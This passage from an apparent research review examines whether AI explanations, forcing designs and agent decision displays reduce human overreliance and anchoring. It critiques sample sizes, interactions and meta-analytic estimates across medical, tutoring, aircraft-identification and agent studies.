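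### Two designs for medical images

Cabitza and colleagues applied related ideas to medical imaging in two designs. The judicial design presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the frictional design shows similar past cases. Both had positive results, but the judicial study had only 10 clinicians and the frictional study only 16.

Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its methods, and give studies with 10 to 19 a moderate rating. The judicial study had ten participants, so it narrowly avoids the high-risk category. The reviewers admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary. They based the limits partly on research into how many experts a panel needs to reach a stable consensus and how many interviews it takes before new ones stop adding information. Neither has much to do with measuring how often people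 accept wrong advice, which requires more participants.

Suppose ten clinicians each see five wrong suggestions and, as a group, accept half of them. If all 50 decisions were independent, the overreliance rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, and the difference between two such groups would have a margin of about ±20 points. Decisions by the same clinician are seldom independent, so the real margins would usually be wider. One clinician who switched from accepting every wrong suggestion to rejecting every one would change the group's rate by ten points.

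The frictional design raised accuracy by about two percentage points. If each of the 16 readers had judged 20 images, that would be about seven more correct readings out of 320. The effect could be real, but confirming one this small would take a much larger study. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether the readers became better at resisting the AI's errors.

### Explanations as questions

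A system can also turn its explanation into a question. For example, someone might claim that a new park reduced crime because crime fell after the park opened. In an ordinary explanation, the system might say that the claim is invalid because one event following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. It could instead ask, "If crime fell after the park opened, does it follow that the park was the cause?" The information is nearly the same, but the reader has to draw the conclusion.

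In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. People recognised flawed statements better when they saw questions than when they saw ordinary explanations or had no help.

This is a promising result, because people can't passively accept a question. But the AI in the experiment was always correct, so the study can't show whether questions reduce overreliance. A question based on a mistaken analysis could be just as misleading as a statement. If the AI wrongly classifies an argument as flawed, a leading question may prompt the reader to look for a flaw that isn't there.

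The effect may also fade. De Jong notes that people who see the same prompts repeatedly may learn to answer them without thinking, just as they learn to dismiss on-screen warnings.

### Showing the choices an agent made

In all the designs so far, the person knows what the AI has decided. This is less true of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and settle details the user never mentioned. In an example from *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price that matches the website, and the teacher checks it carefully. But the agent has assumed that all the children live in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. Checking the price against the website could not have revealed that assumption.

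All 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) had trouble reconstructing what an agent they used had decided and why. One, whose agent sometimes listed its decisions with reasons, reported following its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, but this suggests that listing the choices doesn't by itself make someone question them.

#### Several results instead of one

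Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people would be less drawn to an agent's result if they also saw the results of other choices it could have made. The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two research questions, one about whether having children affects extramarital affairs and the other about what decides fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses whose results ranged from negative to positive.

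For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine, lined up to show which choices had produced which result. Both displays included the reasons for each choice and the code. Participants stated their beliefs before and after, and the researchers calculated how much weight participants gave to the extreme result.

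| | Change when people saw several analyses | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 s | 103 to 173 |
| Effort due to the task's complexity (1–9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Effort due to the presentation (1–9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Effort that helps learning (1–9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 |

People moved much less towards the extreme result when they could see other results, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. However, they took more than two extra minutes per question, and the task was more demanding. About two-thirds still preferred the display with several analyses, so unlike the forcing designs, this one was both effective and fairly popular.

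The paper calls a high weight on the extreme result overreliance, but none of the nine results was wrong, so the experiment measured something closer to anchoring. The weight could also have fallen without people trusting the AI any less. Suppose someone's first estimate is 0, the single result is 10 and they move halfway, to 5. Their weight of advice is 0.5. If the display instead shows results of 2, 4 and 10, and they move halfway to the middle one, they end at 2. Their weight on the extreme result is now 0.2, although they were just as willing to follow the AI. People did better mainly because they had better information, which is a good reason to show it.

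The researchers also departed from their registered plan by removing weights below −0.5 or above 1.5, because the data contained large outliers. The effect is big enough that removing them probably doesn't explain it, but a repeat study would help.

The number of alternatives people need is less certain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that three may be a good compromise, since going from three to nine brought smaller changes. But every interval in that comparison includes zero. The effect on weight, for example, was −0.08, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.10. The three analyses were the lowest, middle and highest of the nine, so an agent would have to run all nine to choose them. Showing only three would therefore save the reader's time but not computation, which the study didn't measure.

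Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or statistical model. This supports showing people alternatives instead of just advising them to consider some. But not everyone used the alternatives well. Some participants looked for the single correct analysis among them, and one chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed. Two worried that researchers could use such a display to pick whichever result they wanted.

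#### Choices shown while the agent works

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed people an agent's choices while it was still running, whereas people in the University of Washington study reviewed the alternatives after the work was done. Their tool, Sidecar, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, adds a second chat beside the agent's own. Below this chat, it lists decisions the agent has made that the user's instructions didn't specify, and ideas the user might want to explore. For example, a person building a website for shared dinners might learn that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes, open the relevant code and draft a correction. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and users can ignore its suggestions.

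Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two open-ended tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and the other half built small web applications. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of was 6 with Sidecar and 4 without. The median rating for mental demand was 5 with Sidecar and 2.5 without. The waits were about equally long in both conditions, so the extra effort came during time that people would have spent waiting anyway. They spent 13% of that time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without.

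Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, in time to step in. This is the most relevant finding for automation bias, but it comes from interviews. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people deferred to the agent less or produced better work, and the tasks had no correct answers to measure against. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the list of decisions from that of the rest of Sidecar, because the comparison group had no second chat. People might have thought of more alternatives with the chat alone.

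The list's usefulness also depended on how well the user could judge what was on it. Sidecar pointed out real gaps in an algorithm to one participant, a designer who didn't write code, but she had no use for this information because she had deliberately left such matters to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and font. Another participant was still following up each suggestion when the next one arrived, and compared the experience to a loop of thinking ahead.

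## Which users are helped by explanations?

An explanation that helps some people and misleads others can have no effect on average. Users differ in how much they know about the task, how much they have used AI, how much they enjoy thinking and how well they understand AI systems, and any of these traits could change how an explanation affects them. But a trait can also make people rely on AI more or less whether or not they see an explanation. The invented overreliance rates below show the difference between a trait that changes an explanation's effect and one that only changes overall reliance.

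| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **The trait changes only the level of reliance** | | |
| Novices | 60% | 50% |
| Experts | 40% | 30% |
| **The trait changes the explanation's effect** | | |
| Novices | 60% | 65% |
| Experts | 60% | 40% |

Experts may accept fewer wrong answers than novices even when an explanation helps both groups equally. Alternatively, the explanation may help experts and slightly harm novices. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to show explanations to some people in each group but not others, then test whether the explanation's effect differs between the groups. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction.

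### Knowledge of the task

People who know a subject can check an explanation against what they know. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested whether four common kinds of explanation helped people understand a model, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. One task was predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which people felt they knew something about. The other was predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land, which they felt they knew little about. On the forest task, many of the explanations helped with none of these three aims. On the reoffending task, feature attributions did best.

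This suggests that knowledge changes the effect of explanations, but Wang and Yin compared tasks rather than users, and the two tasks differ in more than familiarity. Familiarity alone also isn't enough to make explanations help. Alufaisan and colleagues also used a reoffending task, and their rule-based explanations made no significant difference to accuracy.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online panel. Both groups judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, and the AI's verdict was wrong on four of every 20. The first row below shows how often people were wrong on the same kinds of cases without AI.

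| | Wrong advice accepted: tutors | Wrong advice accepted: others | Right advice rejected: tutors | Right advice rejected: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (errors) | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasons and highlights | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

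The tutors relied on the AI less than the other participants did in every format, whether it was right or wrong. Across all participants, written reasons significantly increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, while highlights had no significant effect on either. Averaged over the versions with and without highlights, the reasons raised overreliance by about 8 percentage points among tutors and 4 among the others, so if anything they influenced the tutors more.

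Chen and colleagues report no test of whether these effects differed. They found a significant difference in overreliance between the two groups when people saw only the verdict, but not when they also saw written reasons. This is weak evidence that reasons narrowed the gap, because each gap has a margin of error of about ±9 or 10 points, and the gap was 12 points again when the reasons came with highlights.

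The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, because the tutors were no better than the others at the task without AI (69.6% correct, compared with 71.4%). Everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed the tutors' advantage. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, so something other than training could explain why they followed the AI less.

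Experiments that give participants relevant knowledge avoid the problem of comparing different kinds of people. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which 40 students evaluated loans. Students relied less on the AI's wrong predictions when they were also given background knowledge about lending. But the experiment compared decisions made with and without that knowledge, so it doesn't show whether knowledge made explanations more useful. The finding that experienced radiologists follow fewer wrong suggestions doesn't show this either.

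### Experience with AI

The clearest sign that a user's traits can change an explanation's effect comes from an experiment designed to study something else, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some of the 283 people in the analysis saw no explanation, and the rest saw a feature attribution presented as highlights, a bar chart or several paragraphs of text written by ChatGPT.

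The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who switches to wrong advice has given up a correct answer, so the switch is always a negative consultation.

| | No experience with AI | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | | |
| All formats | 40.2% | 32.3% |
| Text | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| **AI right** | | |
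| All formats | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Text | 76.7% | 51.1% |

With text explanations, people without AI experience switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience were less easily persuaded and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Spillner and colleagues do not report how many trials the 73.3% and 36.9% are based on, but the overall switching rates and the rise in accuracy imply roughly 480 trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer. If these were spread evenly over the participants, about 125 involved text, and about a fifth of those came from people without AI experience. The 73.3% is therefore probably based on around 30 trials by about 15 people, and the 36.9% on around 100 trials.

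If the 30 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 73.3% would be about ±16 points. It is probably wider, because each person contributed about two trials. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, but the true gap could be much smaller than 36 points.

The researchers also modeled the interaction between text and AI experience. Text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people without AI experience and by about 1.8 for people with it, a ratio of 0.28 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.88). Experience therefore seems to have changed the effect of the text as well as the level of reliance. But the model combines right and wrong advice, so it shows only that experienced people were harder to persuade and can't establish whether they were better at spotting errors. The separate rates for right and wrong advice are only descriptive.

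Experienced participants who saw bar charts still switched to wrong answers 59.0% of the time. Their average across all formats was 32.3%, so those who saw highlights or no explanation must have switched much less often, perhaps about 20% of the time. The text may therefore have made even experienced people switch to wrong answers more often.

### Need for cognition

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, may read explanations more carefully and so gain more from them. Or they may check the AI's answer even without an explanation, in which case explanations would mainly help everyone else.

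Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing designs helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low need. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient to remove from a meal and the right replacement when the AI was wrong.

| | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choices correct** | | |
| High need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |
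| **Correct ingredient to remove** | | |
| High need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |

For both choices together, high scorers improved by nine points, which was statistically significant, and low scorers by three, which was not. But the six-point difference between the groups has a margin of roughly ±8, based on the standard errors, so it doesn't establish that high scorers improved more. On the choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts.

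Both kinds of design included explanations, so this result concerns the effect of forcing people to think, not the effect of explanations. With the simple designs, low scorers accepted the AI's wrong suggestion in full 22% of the time, compared with 39% for high scorers. The low scorers were no better at catching errors and instead made more mistakes of their own.

The maze experiments tested explanations more directly. Before collecting data, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the effect of a highlighted path in the largest mazes would depend on people's need for cognition, meaning how much they like effortful thinking. They expected people high in this trait to check the AI's answer with or without the path. The estimated interaction was 0.35 (95% interval −0.76 to 1.49), so there was no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

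The researchers did find an interaction in an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes. The difference in overreliance between people with and without the path shrank as need for cognition rose. The researchers suggest that the largest mazes were so hard that even people who enjoy thinking deferred to the AI.

By contrast, de Jong and colleagues report that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations when finding shortest paths and correcting text. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* also mentions that a larger experiment, on scepticism about ChatGPT's answers, had a result similar to Buçinca's.

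These findings may depend on how much work the explanation leaves to the reader. A highlighted maze path leaves little to check, which helps people who would otherwise not bother. Readers still have to work through a partly marked route or a list of ingredients, which favours people who enjoy that kind of effort. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same people explanations that take different amounts of effort.

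### AI literacy

AI literacy means understanding what AI systems can and can't do, while experience only means having used them. Romeo and Conti conclude that higher AI literacy leads to appropriate reliance, citing two experiments. In one, by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates, and those who had been told about possible system errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. Such a warning may be useful, but it isn't the same as general AI literacy. Romeo and Conti also caution that explanations that are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy.

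*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. An index from 0 to 1 combined their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it.

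According to the model, people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

The evidence for a decline at high scores is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a minority of participants, with very few near the top. The model predicts 16% for a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At that score the prediction is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, while three-quarters of participants scored below roughly 0.31.

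The switching rates also combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so a lower rate doesn't show that reliance was more appropriate. And because no participant saw an explanation, the experiment can't show that literacy changes how people respond to one.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did analyse wrong advice separately. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. On the easier cases, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The paper also reports similar rates of rejecting right advice, but these seem to include people who had already answered correctly and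 had no reason to switch.

The cadets scored much higher on the AI index than the public (0.41 on average, compared with 0.25), but this may not explain the difference between the groups. When the advice was wrong, being a cadet significantly predicted who followed it, but the index score did not. The analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the curve in the earlier results. Cadets also differ from the public in military training and motivation, and they took the survey three years later. Again, no participants saw explanations.

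### Why subgroup results need replication

Comparing the effect of explanations on two kinds of people takes far more data than measuring their average effect. Suppose 100 people see only an AI's answers and another 100 also see explanations. If individual overreliance rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the estimated average effect has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

If the researchers divide each group in half by need for cognition, the explanation's effect within each half has a margin of about ±12 points, and the difference between the two effects has a margin of about ±17. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average effect would take 800 people instead of 200. An uneven split widens the margin on the difference further, as in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, where few participants had no AI experience.

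Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. If the explanation really helped one half of the participants five points more than the other, a difference in that direction would be significant in the study of 200 people only if the estimate was at least 17 points. The published figure would then be more than three times the true difference, even if the researchers had done nothing wrong.

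The risk of a chance finding grows when researchers test many combinations. Spillner and colleagues included interactions between pairs of factors in their model, which could mean up to 18 tests, and only the interaction between AI experience and text was significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 18 tests would be significant by chance even if none of the interactions were real. A new experiment could test only that interaction, chosen in advance, recruit enough people who have never used AI, and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

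## What do reviews find, and how far do laboratory results carry over?

Many of the experiments so far were too small to settle whether explanations reduce automation bias or anchoring. Reviews that combine these experiments can draw on thousands of participants, but most of the experiments measured accuracy rather than overreliance. They also share features that may be uncommon in real work, such as an AI that is wrong in a fifth of cases.

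### Which biases do reviewers say explanations reduce?

In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) started with 285 papers and analysed the 37 that revealed cognitive biases in how people interact with explainable AI. They identified 53 biases. Some affect how designers build explanations, some distort the studies that evaluate explanations, and others weaken or strengthen when people see an explanation.

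According to Brand's 2023 summary of the review, the main bias that explanations reduced was excessive optimism about an algorithm before using it. Brand doesn't list automation bias or anchoring among the biases reduced, and says explanations can make overreliance worse. Lower expectations might lead people to check more, but a doctor who knows that a tool makes mistakes can still accept a wrong recommendation.

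Romeo and Conti cite some of Bertrand and colleagues' reasons why explanations can backfire. People may trust an AI more after seeing any explanation at all, and longer explanations seem more plausible. Visual explanations may increase misplaced trust through confirmation bias.

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. For example, Naiseh and colleagues tested several types of explanation with 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly helped them detect wrong recommendations. When Jacobs and colleagues tested explanations for antidepressant choices, the simplest ones were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations had a different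 drawback, making personnel selection more mentally demanding.

The number of participants in Romeo and Conti's review makes the evidence on explanations look stronger than it is, because nearly half of them took part in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, in which nobody saw an explanation. The review also excluded conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this question.

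The reviews recommend designs that make users verify the AI's advice. Part of the support comes from Kupfer and colleagues' experiment on selecting job candidates, in which people who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. This may be because careful people both check more and decide better. More checking also doesn't guarantee better decisions. When the researchers condensed each candidate's information into a single score, people checked less, but their decisions did not get significantly worse.

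*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* describes a much larger review of 229 texts, selected from 26,290 records. Its preliminary conclusion is that nobody can yet say whether explanations work in general or which types work across different settings.

### The pooled estimates

A meta-analysis puts results from different experiments on a common scale and averages them. The usual scale is the standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In many of these experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy is around 10 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 is roughly one percentage point of accuracy.

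Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled experiments from nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Both compared people who received AI advice and explanations with people who received only the advice and with people who had no AI.

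Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, studied whether people with AI outperform people alone, and whether they outperform the better of the person and the AI working separately. They returned to these questions in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents did most of that analysis, from finding papers to extracting results.

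| | Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice vs no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | Explained advice vs no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explained advice vs advice alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | Explained advice vs advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | People with AI vs people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
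| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | People with AI vs people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | People with AI vs the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | People with AI vs the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI advice with an explanation raises accuracy by perhaps five or six points over having no AI, but the explanation accounts for only about one of those points.

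Even that point is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws in its methods, such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The standardised difference was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

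An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in another experiment could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, or from about six points worse to seven points better. Haag found less variation, most of it due to a few unusual results, and no significant difference between feature attribution, examples and counterfactuals. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that the same format can allow verification in one task but not in another. Haag did not analyze reasons written by language models as a separate type.

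*AutoAnalysis* seems more favourable to explanations. The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks or in how good the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. The analysis also doesn't compare advice that comes with an explanation to the same advice without one.

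The negative estimates don't measure overreliance either, because they average it with underreliance. If the AI is better than the person, the pair does worse than the AI alone only when the person loses more by rejecting right advice than they gain by correcting wrong advice, which is underreliance. If the person is better, the pair does worse than the person alone only when the AI's errors do more harm than its right answers do good, which is overreliance.

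### Why higher accuracy doesn't show less overreliance

In a two-option task, the effect of an explanation on accuracy is

change in accuracy = *p* × (change in right advice accepted) − (1 − *p*) × (change in wrong advice accepted)

where *p* is again the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each row below produces the same one-point gain, about the size of the pooled estimates.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
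|---|---|---|
| Up 1.25 points | No change | Up 1 point |
| No change | Down 5 points | Up 1 point |
| Up 2.5 points | Up 5 points | Up 1 point |

The explanation reduces automation bias in the second row and increases it in the third. A meta-analysis of accuracy can't tell them apart.

In Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explained advice with advice alone, the largest gain came from an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues, in which people chose insulin doses with advice from an AI. Average accuracy was 65% with the advice alone, 70% with a rule explaining it and 73% with an example. But both explanations also made people follow the AI significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. The groups were small, and the original analysis found no significant difference in accuracy.

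Another experiment in the same meta-analysis suggests that explanations can improve accuracy by helping people catch the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge whether the fat content of a photographed meal exceeded a certain level. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% with the AI's advice alone. Explanations based on examples helped people recognise wrong advice better than those based on rules, although people preferred and trusted the rules more.

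Fok and Weld raise the same problem about experiments in which explanations improved accuracy but people still did no better than the AI. They note that the explanations may simply have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier studies that did measure reliance for looking only at overreliance and not comparing it with people's unaided decisions.

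### Simulated systems and planted errors

Even separate rates for right and wrong advice can be misleading if the errors differ from those a real system makes. Vasconcelos and colleagues paired every wrong exit with a path that crossed a wall, and Rastogi and colleagues created errors by reversing correct predictions that people could plausibly overrule. A real model often fails because a case is ambiguous or its data lack an important fact, and its explanation may still look reasonable. Experiments with planted, visible errors therefore probably overstate how much explanations help.

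Researchers can also exaggerate the harm that explanations do. Bansal and colleagues wrote arguments to support the AI's wrong answers to law-school admission questions, and Irons and colleagues told a language model to justify whatever answer it received. A model allowed to express doubt might have given readers more warning that an answer was wrong.

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reports one of the most favourable findings for explanations, but that finding also depends on cases with deliberately discordant AI results. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps. In the discordant cases without heatmaps, automation bias occurred 36.1% of the time and anchoring 33.9%. With heatmaps, both fell to about 17%.

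These reductions in both biases are large, but the study included only six specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the three conditions as sequential and lists heatmaps last. If everyone read in that order, the radiologists could have remembered some cases or become warier of the AI before they saw the heatmaps. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no such reduction in an experiment with 92 radiologists.

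### Paid participants and professionals

Online participants often earn more per hour by working faster, and a wrong answer has little consequence for them. This probably makes them accept more wrong advice than people with something at stake do. In the maze experiments, a higher bonus reduced overreliance. *AutoAnalysis* also found that online crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did.

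According to the review of 229 texts, researchers frequently test general users on decisions that would require expertise in practice. This could bias the measured benefit of an explanation in either direction. Someone with little motivation may gain a lot from a highlighted path that takes a second to check, while a professional might have checked the answer anyway, so experiments with easy explanations could overstate the benefit for professionals. But a professional may also spot an error in a technical explanation that a layperson can't judge, in which case the experiments would understate the benefit.

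Professionals also bring their own opinions to a decision. Romeo and Conti describe three studies, including one with 124 police officers, that found little sign of automation bias. Participants instead tended to accept advice that matched what they already believed. People who have no opinion about a stranger's biography or a used car may defer more readily, so experiments on such tasks could overstate automation bias among experts. These experiments could also miss the risk that an expert uses an explanation to defend a mistaken first judgment.

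### Frequent errors

The AI in these experiments was often wrong 20% to 40% of the time, and in some experiments half the time. Researchers have a practical reason for this, because if an AI were wrong 1% of the time, a participant would have to judge 500 cases to see five errors.

Frequent errors in laboratory tasks probably keep people more alert than they would be at work. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people often stop evaluating a system's output once they consider it highly reliable. When a deployed system rarely fails, people may therefore accept fewer errors in total but a larger share of the errors it makes. The cost-benefit account implies that they also have less reason to check its explanations.

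The AI's error rate also affects whether an explanation is worth having. Suppose an explanation lowers overreliance from 60% to 40% but raises the rejection of right advice from 5% to 7%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 two-option decisions.

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers accepted | 40 | 2 |
| More right answers rejected | 16 | about 20 |
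| Change in total mistakes | 24 fewer | about 18 more |

With the more accurate AI, the explanation is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true when the wrong answer misses a cancer, but not for most estimates of used-car prices.

### Long series of tasks

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that experiments might create some of the overreliance they measure. Earlier studies had often given people 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row, which could tire them and make them careless.

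At LMU Munich, 47 participants each assigned professions to 50 short biographies with help from an AI. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, on a schedule they chose. Within each group, some participants saw highlighted words explaining the AI's answer. The AI was wrong about one biography in every set of five, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

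In the single session, the fitted overreliance rate rose from about 47% in the first set to 60% in the last. People without explanations also sped up, from about 24 seconds per biography to 10. Their agreement with the AI rose by about 11 percentage points across all the biographies, so they must have accepted more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

Fatigue could explain the overreliance, but so could growing trust in an AI that is usually right, which would also happen at work. Splitting the task into short sessions was meant to distinguish between the two, but overreliance was no lower in the short sessions, and in one analysis it was higher. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may not have been less tiring.

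The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in the comparison between participants. In the short sessions, overreliance rose over time with explanations and fell slightly without them. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this difference because the groups were small.

If fatigue is the cause, long experiments overstate how much someone who consults an AI once a day would over-rely on it. They may also understate the benefit of explanations, because tired people are less likely to read them. But for a radiologist who reads dozens of screening mammograms in a row, a long experiment may be more realistic than a short one.

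### Evidence closer to real use

Lane and colleagues' experiment avoids some of these problems, because the screeners judged real entries to an MIT competition and GPT-4 wrote the rationales. The rationales made screeners follow some recommendations more often without improving their decisions, so written reasons probably persuade people outside artificial puzzles too. But the experiment covered only one competition, and it doesn't show how people would respond after months of using the same system.

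Everyday use is also harder to study because nobody may know at the time which advice is wrong. A maze has a known exit, but nobody learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded, and a missed tumour may take years to appear. To measure overreliance in a hospital, researchers would have to rely on expert judgments, as Lane and colleagues did, or follow patients until the correct diagnosis became clear, including patients whose doctors had agreed with the AI.
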